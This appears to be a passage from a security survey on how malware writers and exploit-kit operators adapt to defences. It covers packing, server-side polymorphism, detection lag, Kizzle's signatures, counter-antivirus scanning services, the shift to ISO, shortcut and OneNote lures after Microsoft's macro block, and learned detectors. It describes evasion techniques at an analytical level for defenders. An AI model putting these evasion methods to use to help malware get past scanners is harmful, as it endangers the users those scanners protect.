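But the study could have missed some progress. It included only files that at least three antivirus products had recognised as malicious, so it would leave out malware whose packer fooled nearly all of them. About 21% of the malware files showed no unpacking, and some of those may have detected the emulator and stopped. The study also did not classify protectors that translate a program into instructions for a private virtual machine and never restore the original code in memory. The lack of a trend is therefore better evidence about ordinary malware than about the most advanced malware.

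The researchers also measured the share of malware in Anubis's collection that used well-known packers. It fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 1.3% in 2013, after staying mostly between 10% and 18% in earlier years. They suggest that malware writers had moved to custom or very simple packers, or that the identification tool's database had gone out of date. A problem with the tool or the collection seems to explain such a sudden drop more easily than thousands of malware writers changing their habits in the same year.

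### Mutation on the attacker's server

A polymorphic virus has to carry its mutation engine, because it makes its new copies on the victims' computers. An analyst with one copy therefore has the engine too, and can use it to produce thousands of variants and check that a scanner catches them all.

An attacker who spreads malware through downloads or email attachments can keep the packer on his own server instead of building an engine into the malware. The packer makes a new file for each victim or batch of victims, which is called server-side polymorphism. Analysts see only the resulting files, so they have to infer how the packer works, and the attacker can change it at any time.

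File hashes provide almost no protection against a server that keeps making new files. If the server makes one every minute and an antivirus company needs an hour to collect a file and distribute its hash, the server will have made about 60 more by then, and no later victim will receive the file the company can block. The attacker lag against such a signature is effectively zero, because the attacker changes the file without waiting for anyone to detect it. A signature for the program inside can still work if the scanner can unpack the file.

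The number of new malicious files is therefore a poor measure of how inventive malware writers are. The best-known counts do not even measure the same thing:

- Virus writers had written more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, the operating system of early PCs, by November 1996, according to Nachenberg.
- Microsoft found more than 45,000 new variants of backdoors, trojans and bots (three kinds of malware) in the second half of 2006, according to Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, in *CloudAV*.
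- VirusTotal analysed an average of more than 680,000 new files a day, according to Aghakhani and colleagues.

The last figure includes harmless files, and Aghakhani and colleagues point out that some of the others are old malware in new packing. The server that makes 1,440 files a day adds all of them to a count of files, even if its owner has written no code for months.

Repacking can distort detection rates too. Suppose a scanner recognises nine of ten malicious programs. Attackers distribute each of those nine as a single file but repack the tenth into 991 different files, none of which the scanner recognises. The scanner then detects 90% of the programs but only 0.9% of the files.

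### How long scanners took to detect new malware

Oberheide and colleagues tested ten antivirus products on 7,220 malware files that the security company Arbor Networks had collected between November 2006 and November 2007. They updated every product once, on the day after the collection ended, and compared how well each did on newer and older files. The table shows results for five of the products, the average for single products, and the result of using all ten together.

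| Product | Files from the last three months | Last month | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 89.2% | 84.0% | 78.5% |
| Trend Micro | 79.4% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| McAfee | 70.5% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| Avast | 62.7% | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Symantec | 60.8% | 38.8% | 45.2% |
| Average of single products | 73.9% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| All ten together | 96.7% | 95.0% | 94.4% |

On average, a single product detected 82% of the files from the whole year but only 52% of those collected on the last day. The collection grew by about 20 files a day, so the last week contained only around 140. With so few files, differences of a few percentage points in the last-week results may be due to chance, which may be why Symantec and Trend Micro did slightly better on the last week than on the last month.

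These figures compare different files on a single day. To measure the delay directly, Oberheide and colleagues scanned the same malware with a year's archive of McAfee's weekly signature files. McAfee eventually detected 5,147 of the 7,220 files, on average about 48 days after Arbor had collected them. The researchers measured this delay only for McAfee, though their summary presents 48 days as the average for antivirus engines in general.

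The true average was probably longer. The reported average leaves out the 2,073 files that McAfee had not detected by the end, some of which it may have detected later. It also counts time only from when Arbor collected a file, and the attacker may have released the file well before that. The weekly signature files introduce a smaller error in the other direction, since McAfee could have issued a signature up to a week before it appeared in the archive.

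Nachenberg's minutes or hours and McAfee's 48 days are compatible because they measure different parts of the work. Nachenberg describes how long an analyst needed once he had the virus. The 48 days also include the time before McAfee obtained the file and decided it was worth a signature. With thousands of new files arriving, most of the defender lag may have come from finding files and choosing which ones needed signatures. If so, writing signatures faster would have shortened the lag very little.

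Researchers now have much larger collections. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) combines VirusTotal results with the submission dates of 635,000 malware samples that security researchers and others shared on MalwareBazaar between September 2020 and November 2023. A submission date, like Arbor's collection date, comes after the malware has begun to circulate, so measuring from it understates how long detection took. The first detection is not necessarily a reliable end point either, because an antivirus product may detect a file one day and miss it after the next update.

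Oberheide and colleagues proposed to shorten the exposure window by sending every new program on a network to a central service that ran all ten products. The service also kept the files and could scan them again later. If a product began detecting one of them after 48 days, administrators could look up which computers had run it.

Using ten products also increases false positives. If each one wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless programs, and their errors are independent, about 1% of harmless programs will set off at least one alarm. An operator could ignore any alarm that only one product raises, but that would not have prevented the false positives on the packed Windows programs, most of which were each wrongly flagged by more than ten products.

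The 94.4% detection rate for recent files was also measured on malware whose writers had little reason to try to evade ten scanners at once, because hardly anyone used that many. If such services had become common, a malware writer could have bought the same ten products and repacked his program until none detected it.

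## Exploit kits and the services that test malware against antivirus

From 2009 at the latest, malware writers could pay a private scanning service to test a file against several antivirus products instead of buying the products themselves. The customers included the operators of exploit kits, software packages that attack the browsers of people who visit a web page and install malware on their computers. Operators keep their kits up to date and rent them to other criminals, who use them to spread their own malware.

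### The layers of a kit

*Kizzle*, by Stock, Livshits and Zorn, compares an exploit kit to an onion. The outer layer is a packer, which unscrambles the rest of the kit in the visitor's browser. Code inside it checks which browser and plug-ins the visitor has. The innermost layer contains the exploits, each of which uses a known flaw in a program such as Internet Explorer, Flash or Java. A typical kit has five to seven exploits. Usable flaws are hard to find, and in 2014 a kit called Nuclear still included an exploit for a flaw in Adobe Reader from 2010.

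Stock and colleagues collected samples of Nuclear from June to August 2014 and dated each change. Many of the changes concerned "eval", a JavaScript command that runs text as a program. Nuclear's packer hid the word by putting filler in the middle, then removed the filler when the packer ran. Spammers had split "Viagra" in much the same way. On 1 June the disguised word was "ev#FFFFFFal". By 14 June it was "e#FFFFFFFval", and in late August the filler was "UluN".

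The packer changed 13 times in three months, and only the 12 August change affected how it worked. Going by the researchers' dates, the changes came an average of 6.6 days apart, with a median of five. The shortest gap was two days. The longest was 23 days, just before the 12 August change, which may have taken more work than new filler.

The inner layers changed only twice in the same period. The author added a check for antivirus software on 29 July and an exploit on 27 August. The researchers had first seen the check in a rival kit, RIG, in May. *Kizzle* (Stock, Livshits and Zorn, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, reproduces such a check, which looks for files installed by Kaspersky's and Trend Micro's products and stops the attack if it finds any. The kit loses some victims this way, but those products have less chance to detect it.

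### How long an antivirus engine missed new versions

The researchers also tested an unnamed, widely used commercial antivirus engine on samples from August 2014. Its signature for the Angler kit matched a string in the part of the page that loaded a Java exploit. On 13 August, Angler's author moved this string into the scrambled part of the kit, which wrote it to the page only if the visitor had a vulnerable version of Java. The engine then missed many Angler samples for roughly six days, until about 19 August.

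This measurement is better than most because the samples arrived daily and show when the variant appeared and when detection recovered. They do not show when the old signature was released, so how long the attacker took to respond to it is unknown. The attacker may not have been responding to the signature at all, since the change also hid the exploit from visitors it could not harm.

Nuclear's author changed its filler on 17, 19 and 22 August. The engine's first new signature after the 17 August change came on 25 August, and the author changed the filler again the next day. If he was responding to the signature, his attacker lag was one day, but he was already changing the filler every few days, so the timing could be a coincidence.

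### How Kizzle writes signatures

Stock and colleagues designed Kizzle to help defenders respond faster by writing signatures automatically. It relies on kit authors reusing the inner layers of their code. For Nuclear and Angler, the unpacked code on any day in August was at least 96% similar to code from an earlier day.

Kizzle works in five steps:

1. It collects web pages with their scripts. In the test, these came from Internet Explorer users who visited pages with ActiveX content, a type of plug-in, and numbered between 80,000 and 500,000 a day.
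2. It converts each script into a sequence of tokens, which record whether each element is a keyword, a name, a punctuation mark or a string of text. Two scripts that differ only in their invented names then look identical.
3. It groups scripts whose token sequences differ only slightly. This produced between 280 and 1,200 groups a day, nearly all of them harmless.
4. It unpacks one script from each group and compares the result with known kits, using a method developed to detect plagiarism in program code.
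5. If the script resembles a known kit, Kizzle finds the longest run of tokens, up to 200, that every script in the group shares. It then turns this run into a signature.

In the last step, Kizzle copies the parts that are the same in every sample and replaces the rest with a pattern. The researchers give an example with three samples:

| Part of the script | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | What the signature accepts |
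|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | Euur1V | jkb0hA | QB0Xk | 5 or 6 letters or digits |
| First string | l9D | uqA | k3LSC | 3 to 5 letters or digits |
| Second string | ev#333399al | ev#ccff00al | ev#33cc00al | Any 11 characters |

The signature describes the packed script, so an ordinary antivirus program can use it without unpacking anything. Kizzle took about 90 minutes to process a day's samples on 50 machines.

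| Kit | Samples | Missed by the antivirus engine | Missed by Kizzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angler | 40,026 | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Sweet Orange | 11,315 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear | 6,106 | 27.4% | 0.1% |
| RIG | 1,409 | 2.1% | 10.2% |
| All four | 58,856 | 10.1% | 0.6% |

(The paper's total for the antivirus engine counts the Nuclear misses twice. The 10.1% corrects this.)

Stock and colleagues report that Kizzle's false negative rate stayed under 5% and its false positive rate under 0.03%. The false negative rate was under 5% for the four kits combined but higher for RIG, which was rare in the data and so short that changing its web addresses could alter half the code. One false positive was PluginDetect, a legitimate program for identifying plug-ins. It overlapped with Nuclear by 79% because kit authors use it too.

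The miss rates probably leave out the time users would have waited for a signature. Nuclear's packer changed on five days in August, and Kizzle's signature for it included the filler text, so the previous day's signature should have failed after most of these changes. If samples arrived evenly, missing Nuclear on five of 31 days would give a miss rate of about 16%. The reported rate is 0.1%, which suggests the researchers tested each day's signatures on the same samples Kizzle had used to write them. In practice, a variant released just after a daily run could go undetected for about a day, which is still much less than the six to eight days the commercial engine took.

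The researchers also counted a sample as a kit only if Kizzle or the antivirus engine had flagged it. They searched the remaining samples for web addresses typical of the kits and found none, but a kit that both systems missed could have used an unfamiliar address.

### What an attacker who knew about Kizzle could change

The developers of Angler and Nuclear were trying to evade existing antivirus products, so the test does not show how well Kizzle would work against attackers trying to evade it. Stock and colleagues consider several possible responses.

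The simplest way to evade Kizzle is to keep changing the packer. Kizzle's signatures are on users' computers, so an attacker can test new versions against them until one gets through, often within minutes. Kizzle would detect the inner code and generate another signature within hours, so the attacker would have to change the packer again. This would take more effort than before, but the attacker could automate much of it.

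He could also insert a random number of useless instructions between the ones that matter, so that the samples no longer share a long run of tokens. The researchers suggest matching several shorter runs instead, but short signatures are more likely to match harmless scripts, as antivirus companies had found with encrypted viruses.

Rewriting the inner code would weaken Kizzle more, because it could no longer connect the new version to a known kit. This is harder to test in advance, since the attacker would have to release the new version and wait to see whether a signature appeared. The defender could also keep some signatures on its own servers, where the attacker could not test against them. But Stock and colleagues cite research showing that programs can rewrite other programs automatically, and Kizzle would be much less effective against a kit that used such a tool on its inner layers.

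Kizzle's reliance on groups is another weakness. It missed some Angler samples on 13 August because there were too few of the new variant to form a group. An attacker might therefore keep groups from forming by sending every visitor a script with a different structure.

The PluginDetect error also suggests a possible poisoning attack. An attacker could copy a popular harmless program into an exploit kit and hope that Kizzle would then flag ordinary pages that contain it. The researchers do not discuss this attack, but an analyst could prevent much of it by keeping a list of well-known programs that Kizzle must not block.

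### Four years of evasion against Google's scanners

Seeing how attackers respond to a scanner over time takes more than a month of samples. *Trends in Circumventing Web-Malware Detection* (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2011) studied four years of data from Google, which had been scanning the web for malware since 2006. By 2011 the scanners were an important target for attackers, since browsers using Google's list of harmful sites showed about 3 million malware warnings a day (Google, 2011).

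Google constantly improved its scanners, so a rise in detected evasion could have meant only that detection had improved. The researchers therefore rescanned stored copies of about 160 million pages from December 2006 to October 2010, using the October 2010 scanner for all of them. This scanner combined four methods, and attackers had ways around each of them.

| Google's method | How attackers got around it | What Rajab and colleagues measured |
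|---|---|---|
| Open the page in a real browser on a simulated computer and watch for new programs | Deliver the malware only after a person clicks, for example on a fake virus warning | Sites with fake antivirus software rose from 1 in January 2007 to 4,230 in September 2010 |
| Open the page in a program that imitates a browser | Test for small differences from a real browser, or bury the exploit in complicated code | The median number of JavaScript function calls before the first exploit rose from about 20 in early 2007 to 70,000 in December 2009 |
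| Scan the page with several antivirus engines | Pack the code | In some months, unpacking it first increased the number of flagged sites by more than 40% |
| Remember domains that have distributed malware | Change domains | The median lifetime of a domain fell from over a month in 2007–2009 to two hours in October 2010 |

The increase in function calls partly reflects changes across the web, since harmless pages also made about ten times as many calls by the end. Some exploits also need more calls than others, so the researchers followed individual exploits. Pages using one Internet Explorer exploit made a median of 7 calls when it first appeared in March 2010 and 813 in July. The exploit had not changed, so the extra calls must have come from the code around it, most likely added to make the page harder to analyse.

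The two-hour domain lifetime is probably an underestimate. Rajab and colleagues measured from their first sighting of a domain to their last, and their data ended on 12 October 2010, so a domain that first appeared that month could not have a measured lifetime of more than 12 days. The median for July was one week, and the cut-off affected it less.

Cloaking could defeat the first three methods at once, leaving Google with only its record of bad domains. In 2008, Google noticed that some malware domains had begun to cloak against its scanners, and it started fetching pages from other IP addresses to compare the results. The share of malicious sites that it could identify only by a link to a known bad domain rose from 7% in 2007–2008 to 48.5% in 2010. Part of the increase came from Google's improving detection of cloaking domains. The paper shows the direction in which attackers moved, but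 it does not date each improvement to the scanners, so readers cannot tell how quickly attackers responded.

Its results for antivirus engines resemble those of Oberheide and colleagues. When the engines scanned sites from a year earlier with the latest signatures, about 40% of the sites they flagged had not set off any engine at the time. Google updated its signatures every two hours, so slow updates are unlikely to explain this. Rajab and colleagues suggest that attackers were testing their code against antivirus products before releasing it.

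### Scanning without sharing

VirusTotal shares the files it receives with antivirus companies, so a malware writer who tests a new file there may help them detect it. Stock and colleagues report that some exploit kit authors tested their files there anyway. Private scanning services, also called counter-antivirus services, run the same kind of test but promise to keep the files secret.

Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* describes one of the largest of these testing services, which opened in 2009 and checked files against more than 35 antivirus engines. A single scan cost $0.15, and 100,000 scans cost $30 a month. The monthly plan allowed a customer to check a file every 26 seconds, so he could learn that an antivirus company had detected his malware as soon as the service installed the new signature. In the adaptation cycle, this would leave almost no gap between t1, when the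 defence appears, and t2, when the attacker notices it.

The service also made it cheap to find a version that antivirus engines didn't detect. If each repacked copy had a hypothetical 20% chance of getting past every engine, the malware writer would need five attempts on average, costing 75 cents in scans.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* summarises the evidence from the trial of Ruslans Bondars, who ran Scan4You from Latvia. A court sentenced him in September 2018, as The Hacker News (2018) also reports. Scan4You had "at least thousands of users", one of whom tested malware that criminals later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops in the United States. The developer of Citadel, which infected more than 11 million computers, built Scan4You's scanner into his malware toolkit so that users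 could test files without visiting the website.

Scan4You earned little by comparison. Trend Micro estimates the service's revenue at about $15,000 a month in 2013, equal to 500 monthly subscriptions. If it had thousands of users at the time, most must have bought scans only occasionally. Trend Micro says revenue may later have doubled or tripled, but its chart shows usage falling from late 2013 until April 2016.

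The service was also less private than it claimed. From April 2012, customers could check whether Trend Micro was blocking a web address, and each check sent the address to Trend Micro's servers. That summer, the company's researchers saw someone in Latvia checking the addresses of an exploit kit called g01pack every day, minutes before its operators used them in attacks. Trend Micro logged such checks for the next five years and passed information to the FBI. The logs are unusual because they record tests that attackers ran before an attack, which researchers can't see if they collect only finished attacks.

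Scan4You's checks stopped on 9 May 2017, after the arrest of Bondars and his partner. Trend Micro looked for signs that customers had moved to a rival, VirusCheckMate, but the number of web addresses checked there stayed about the same in May and June. The company concluded that most of Scan4You's users had stopped using such services. This is weak evidence, because it covers only a few weeks and one competitor, and Trend Micro could not see most file scans. Some experienced criminals also ran their own scanners.

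### AVCheck and the price of crypting

Customers could also have gone to AVCheck. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used AVCheck and three related sites for more than a decade before police seized them on 27 May 2025. AVCheck was therefore probably already running when Scan4You closed. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls it one of the largest services of its kind. It was advertised as a "scantime" checker, which tests files before they run, according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. A product that watches what a program does could still have caught malware that passed.

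Dutch police later arrested a 33-year-old man at Schiphol Airport on suspicion of operating AVCheck, according to SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands*. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) dates the arrest to January 2026.

The other three sites, Cryptor.biz, Cryptor.live and Crypt.guru, sold crypting, the use of software to make malware harder for antivirus programs to detect. Customers could have their malware crypted, test it on AVCheck and repeat until no product flagged it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites were selling. In court filings quoted by The Record, the FBI connected Cryptor.biz to the Ryuk ransomware group and to at least 37 other investigations.

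The Record reports that crypting services advertised on criminal forums charge $15 to $1,000, depending on how many times the customer wants to test his malware. The range may therefore include scanning, and it does not come from the seized sites' own price lists. A customer who paid $15 each time to have his malware crypted every 6.6 days, as often as Nuclear's packer changed, would spend about $68 a month.

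## Malicious attachments after Microsoft blocked macros

In 2022 Microsoft blocked Office macros, which criminals had used to deliver malware for almost two decades, according to Proofpoint's *The Human Factor 2023* (2023). A macro is a small program stored inside a document. Companies use macros to automate routine work, so an email filter that rejected every document containing one would cause many false positives.

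Most macros are written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). Excel also runs an older kind, XL4. By default, Office did not run the macros in a downloaded document until the user clicked a button marked "Enable content", so the attacker had to persuade the victim to click it. Sophos describes documents that showed which button to click, often with an arrow, and gave a believable reason to click it.

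### What the block changed, and when

Windows attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to files that come from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that a marked document with macros now opens with a warning that has no "Enable content" button. A user who wants the macros has to open the file's properties and tick "Unblock". The change applies only to Office on Windows, and it exempts macros signed by a publisher the computer trusts. Company administrators had been able to impose a similar block since Office 2016, according to Microsoft, so the new default mattered most on computers where nobody had.

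Microsoft releases Office updates through several channels, and the block reached them at different times.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Microsoft announces that it will block XL4 macros by default |
| February 2022 | Microsoft announces the same for VBA macros in files from the internet |
| 12 April 2022 | The VBA block starts to reach users of preview versions |
| 7 July 2022 | Microsoft says it is withdrawing the block from the Current Channel |
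| 27 July 2022 | Rollout to the Current Channel resumes |
| 11 October 2022 | The block reaches the Monthly Enterprise Channel |
| 10 January 2023 | The block reaches the Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel, the slowest |

Some of these dates are uncertain. CrowdStrike's *QakBot eCrime Campaign Leverages Microsoft OneNote Attachments* puts the XL4 announcement in November 2021. In a notice dated 7 July, which AskWoody reproduces, Microsoft attributed the withdrawal of the block to user feedback, but Office Watch found that a user had already asked about the missing block on 6 July. Although Microsoft's list of release dates gives only 27 July for the Current Channel, some users on that channel must have received the block earlier, because Microsoft had already withdrawn it by then.

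### Disk images and shortcut files

The email security company Proofpoint defines a campaign as a series of related actions by one attacker, and its researchers analyse each one by hand. Proofpoint saw just under 70 campaigns with VBA macros in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022, according to Computer Weekly. Its report *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* says that campaigns with macros of either kind fell by about 66% over those months, while campaigns with container files or shortcuts rose by nearly 175%.

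A container file holds other files. The most important kind was the ISO file, or disk image, which Windows opens as if it were a disc. Windows marked the ISO file as coming from the internet but did not mark the files inside it, so a macro document delivered this way escaped the new block. Part of the shift to containers may therefore have been a new way of delivering the same macros. Attackers also used containers to deliver shortcuts (LNK files), which start another program when opened and need no macro.

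ISO campaigns rose by more than 150% and LNK campaigns by 1,675%. The LNK percentage is so large because few attackers had used shortcut files before. The smallest whole numbers that produce it are 4 campaigns in October and 71 in June.

October 2021 was also a busy month for macros. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) counts nearly 700 VBA campaigns in 2021, or about 58 a month. The June figure is about 64% below that average, compared with 70% below the October figure. The total for both kinds of macro fell by nearly 66% in 2022, and macros had almost disappeared from the counts by early 2023.

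Despite the overall fall, the number of VBA campaigns rose slightly in March and April 2022, after the announcement. Proofpoint could not attribute the rise to any single group. Many attackers evidently kept using macros while they still worked.

Microsoft fixed the fault with ISO files in November 2022. CrowdStrike saw their use begin to decline shortly afterwards and credits the fix, but its chart covers only one month before it. IBM separately found that ISO files made up only 3% of malicious containers and archives in 2023. It thinks email filters had adjusted, since legitimate senders rarely email disk images, and the two explanations may both be right.

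### OneNote files and what followed

Attackers hid malicious files in pages of OneNote, Microsoft's digital notebook program, behind a picture of a button. The victim had to double-click the button and then dismiss a warning. Proofpoint counted six such campaigns in December 2022 and more than 50 in January 2023. The earliest date in its list of files and addresses from these campaigns is 13 December. One of the most prolific groups, which Proofpoint calls TA577, adopted the method 49 days later, on 31 January. TA577 is an initial access broker, a group that breaks into computers and lets ransomware gangs in.

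Other replacements took longer to spread. In HTML smuggling, an attached web page assembles the malicious file on the victim's computer, so the finished file does not pass through the mail filter. Cybersecurity Dive reports that TA577 and TA570 were the first groups known to use it in this period and that others followed after October 2022. The table combines these reports with SC Media's dates for shortcut files and IBM's figures.

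| Format | Early use | Wide use | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO files | Before the VBA announcement | First half of 2022 | After November 2022 |
| Shortcut files | A few campaigns by October 2021 | Peaks in June and September 2022 | After September 2022 |
| HTML smuggling | Sharp rise from June 2022 | Peak in October 2022, then again from February 2023 | Down 96% in 2023 |
| OneNote files | 13 December 2022 | January 2023 | After March 2023 |
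| PDF files with links | Several groups from December 2022 | Early 2023 | Still in use in December 2023 |

Microsoft announced on 28 March 2023 that OneNote would stop opening 120 types of embedded file, according to Binary Defense. Users could still save such a file and then open it. According to Microsoft's *OneNote blocks embedded files that have dangerous extensions*, the rollout began on 1 May 2023 and reached the slowest update channel on 9 January 2024. The block therefore began to reach users 139 days after the first dated campaign.

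IBM saw very little malicious use of OneNote after March 2023 and thinks Microsoft's restriction was the likely reason. But no users had the restriction before May, so it cannot have directly caused the decline. Attackers may have reacted to the announcement, or other defences may have improved. Many antivirus products had missed the January samples, and CrowdStrike was advising companies to block OneNote attachments at the mail server, an easy step for companies that never receive them. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had also quietly fixed a bug that kept the Mark of the Web off OneNote attachments.

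Attackers then relied more on links, in the email or in an attached PDF. Companies can do without disk images and notebooks in their email, but they need links and PDFs. Some attackers also went back to Office files, using a flaw in an old Office component that let them attack without macros. Microsoft had patched the flaw in November 2017, but IBM saw attackers use it more, and it became the most common exploit in malicious documents.

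Those exploits may explain why VirusTotal's *Malware Trends Report* shows peaks in suspicious Word and Excel files in May 2023, even though IBM found almost no macro emails after late March. IBM also recorded a surge of the old exploit that May. HP still reported malicious macros in early 2024, according to *Cyber Ad-versaries using analytics to measure “Victims per Click”* (Alsop, 2024).

### When to start the clock

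Attacker lag is normally measured from the date a defence is deployed. Microsoft announced the macro block months in advance and deployed it in stages, so the measured lag depends heavily on the starting date chosen.

Emotet, the botnet that sent the most malicious email in 2022, had usually spread through Word and Excel documents. By 22 April 2022, according to the security consultancy Kroll, one of its most active parts had switched to sending shortcut files in password-protected archives. The table compares this switch with the first OneNote campaigns.

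| Clock starts | Emotet's shortcut files, 22 April 2022 | First OneNote campaigns, 13 December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| XL4 announcement, October 2021 | About 6 months | About 14 months |
| VBA announcement, February 2022 | About 2 months | About 10 months |
| Preview versions, 12 April 2022 | 10 days | 245 days |
| Current Channel, 27 July 2022 | −96 days | 139 days |
| Slowest channel, 10 January 2023 | −263 days | −28 days |

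A negative lag means that the attacker changed before the defence arrived. Much of the wider shift also came early, since the 66% fall Proofpoint reported was complete by June 2022, before the final rollout to ordinary users began. Someone who measured only from enforcement might conclude that the block had little to do with the shift.

For Emotet, it makes more sense to measure the lag from the announcement, because attackers then knew that their method would soon fail and had time to test others. Few potential victims would have been running preview versions, so the ten days from the preview are weak evidence of a fast reaction. For OneNote, the best starting point is November 2022, rather than the announcement or enforcement of the macro block. ISO files got past the block until Microsoft fixed the problem that month, so attackers didn't need something new before then. The lag from that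 fix was roughly a month.

Announcing a block in advance probably shortens the measured lag between enforcement and attackers' adaptation in most cases, because attackers can prepare before the block takes effect. The announcement may also help defenders if attackers abandon a method while many computers are still vulnerable to it. Companies need warning too, since a sudden block would break the macros they depend on.

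### Other reasons for the shift

Much else changed around the time of the macro block, so the timing alone can't show how attackers responded to it. Proofpoint tracked 15 groups that used ISO files between October 2021 and June 2022. More than half began after January 2022, so up to seven were already using them before Microsoft announced the VBA block. Those early users may have been responding to the XL4 announcement or to ordinary email filters.

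Emotet distorts the counts too. Police took it offline in January 2021, but it returned and sent more than 25 million messages in 2022, according to Proofpoint's *2023 Human Factor Report* (2023). Its campaigns caused a spike in XL4 macros in March 2022, and macro use fell when Emotet became inactive. Counting campaigns instead of messages reduces this distortion, because a campaign of a million messages counts the same as one of a thousand, but it doesn't show how many people each method reached.

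New opportunities also drew attackers away from macros. In May 2022, researchers disclosed Follina, a flaw in a Windows support tool. Darktrace reports that the criminals behind Qakbot, malware that often preceded ransomware, moved from macros to HTML smuggling, exploited Follina and later used OneNote. Some of those changes would probably have happened without Microsoft's block. The later figures are harder to interpret because police disrupted Qakbot in August 2023 and TA577 had to switch to other malware.

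Most of the detailed counts come from Proofpoint, which sees its own customers' mail and chooses which threats to analyse as campaigns. IBM's figures point in the same direction, with a 93% fall in emails with VBA macros from 2022 to 2023. The macro block is still the best explanation for such a large and lasting fall, because attackers who only wanted variety would have had no reason to give up a method that worked.

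No single method replaced macros. Proofpoint found that attackers kept testing new ones, and that when one group adopted a technique, others often copied it within weeks or months.

### Lures that ask the victim to run a command

ClickFix is a lure in which a web page or message claims that something needs fixing, or that visitors must prove they are human, and tells them to run a command that installs malware. The macro block does not apply because the victim never opens an Office document. The method relies on persuasion, as did the old arrow pointing at "Enable content", but the victim now has to run a command rather than click a button.

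TA584, another initial access broker, took up ClickFix in 2025, according to SANS, a security training organisation. The group's campaigns typically send tens of thousands of messages to hundreds of organisations, so the lure was reaching many people by then. This evidence covers only one prominent group, and does not show what share of all attacks used ClickFix or whether the change was connected to Microsoft's decision three years earlier.

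Email counts are also a poor measure of how common ClickFix is. They can include ClickFix pages linked from emails, but they leave out victims who come across one while browsing. A better measure would be the share of investigated infections that began with a command the victim ran, though investigators would have to distinguish those commands from ones that malware ran on its own.

### Fewer infections or a different route

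Nearly all the figures above describe what attackers sent. They show that attackers changed how they delivered malware, but infections could have fallen, stayed level or risen as macro emails declined.

Cofense (2023) found Qakbot in people's inboxes 185% more often than Emotet in the first quarter of 2023, although Emotet could send far more mail when active. Qakbot's distributors had changed formats repeatedly, whereas Proofpoint thought Emotet was slow to adapt to the loss of macros. But Qakbot was active for two months of the quarter and Emotet for only one, so Qakbot reached inboxes only about 1.4 times as often per active month. These figures also don't show how many deliveries led to infections.

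The new routes worked for some groups. IBM saw several of TA577's 2023 campaigns end in Qakbot infections. Attackers could also send links, which needed no new file format and already made up about three-quarters of the email threats Proofpoint saw in 2022.

The block still seems likely to have modestly reduced infections, although nobody can estimate by how much from counts of email. Criminals had used macros for almost two decades, while OneNote files were useful to them for about three months. Changing methods often takes attackers time, and less capable ones may not have kept up.

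The staggered rollout offers a way to find out. Between 27 July 2022 and 10 January 2023, the block was rolling out to Current Channel users but had not yet reached those on the slowest channel. Microsoft also makes the antivirus program built into Windows, so it could compare infections by any route in the two groups. The users still waiting would provide a comparison group, which Guerra and colleagues' study of SpamAssassin's rules lacked.

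In an invented example, infections fall from 40 to 25 per 100,000 computers in the first group and from 40 to 32 in the second. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −15 − (−8) = −7, or 7 fewer infections per 100,000 computers. The comparison would have to exclude companies that had already blocked macros themselves.

This comparison would probably underestimate the benefit. Attackers sending mass email can't easily tell which update channel a recipient uses, so those who give up macros give them up for every recipient. The block would therefore cause some of the fall in the second group too, but the calculation would subtract that part.

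## Malware detectors that learn from data

Blocking macros closed one way into a computer, but antivirus programs still have to classify files that arrive by other routes, including files no analyst has seen. Antivirus companies have therefore added detectors that learn from examples, much as word filters do for spam.

### From patterns to scores

A learned detector measures many properties of a file, called features, and combines them into a score, whereas a signature either matches the file or does not. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that turns each file into 2,568 numbers. These record, among other things, the file's size, how often each byte value occurs and which of 76 revealing strings or patterns it contains. A training program uses labelled files to build 500 small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree applies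 a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers and produces a value, and these values add up to the file's score.

Small changes to a file usually have little effect on such a score. Changing one byte of the Mimikatz file that Stevens scanned would defeat its hash signature but would alter the share of any byte value by only 0.002 percentage points. Antivirus companies therefore use learned detectors to look for new malware and variants that no longer match a signature. However, such detectors can learn to flag harmless programs as suspicious just because they are packed.

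### Testing on shuffled dates

Researchers often test a detector by randomly splitting their files into ten parts, training it on nine and testing it on the tenth, then repeating this until every part has been used for testing. In each round, the detector never trains on the files it is tested on, but it may train on newer files from the same malware families, which would not be available in real use.

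Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They tested two well-known research detectors. DREBIN gives weights to features of an app's code, and MaMaDroid looks at which functions call which others. The researchers scored both with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

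F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with 75% precision and 48% recall has an F1 of about 0.58.

| How the researchers divided the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Dates shuffled | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

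Only the last row resembles real use. In the second row, the detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, the same mistake Martins da Cruz and Cormack found in spam filters.

The share of malware in the test also affects the result. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even though the training apps were older than the test apps. High precision is easy to achieve when there are so few harmless apps to flag by mistake.

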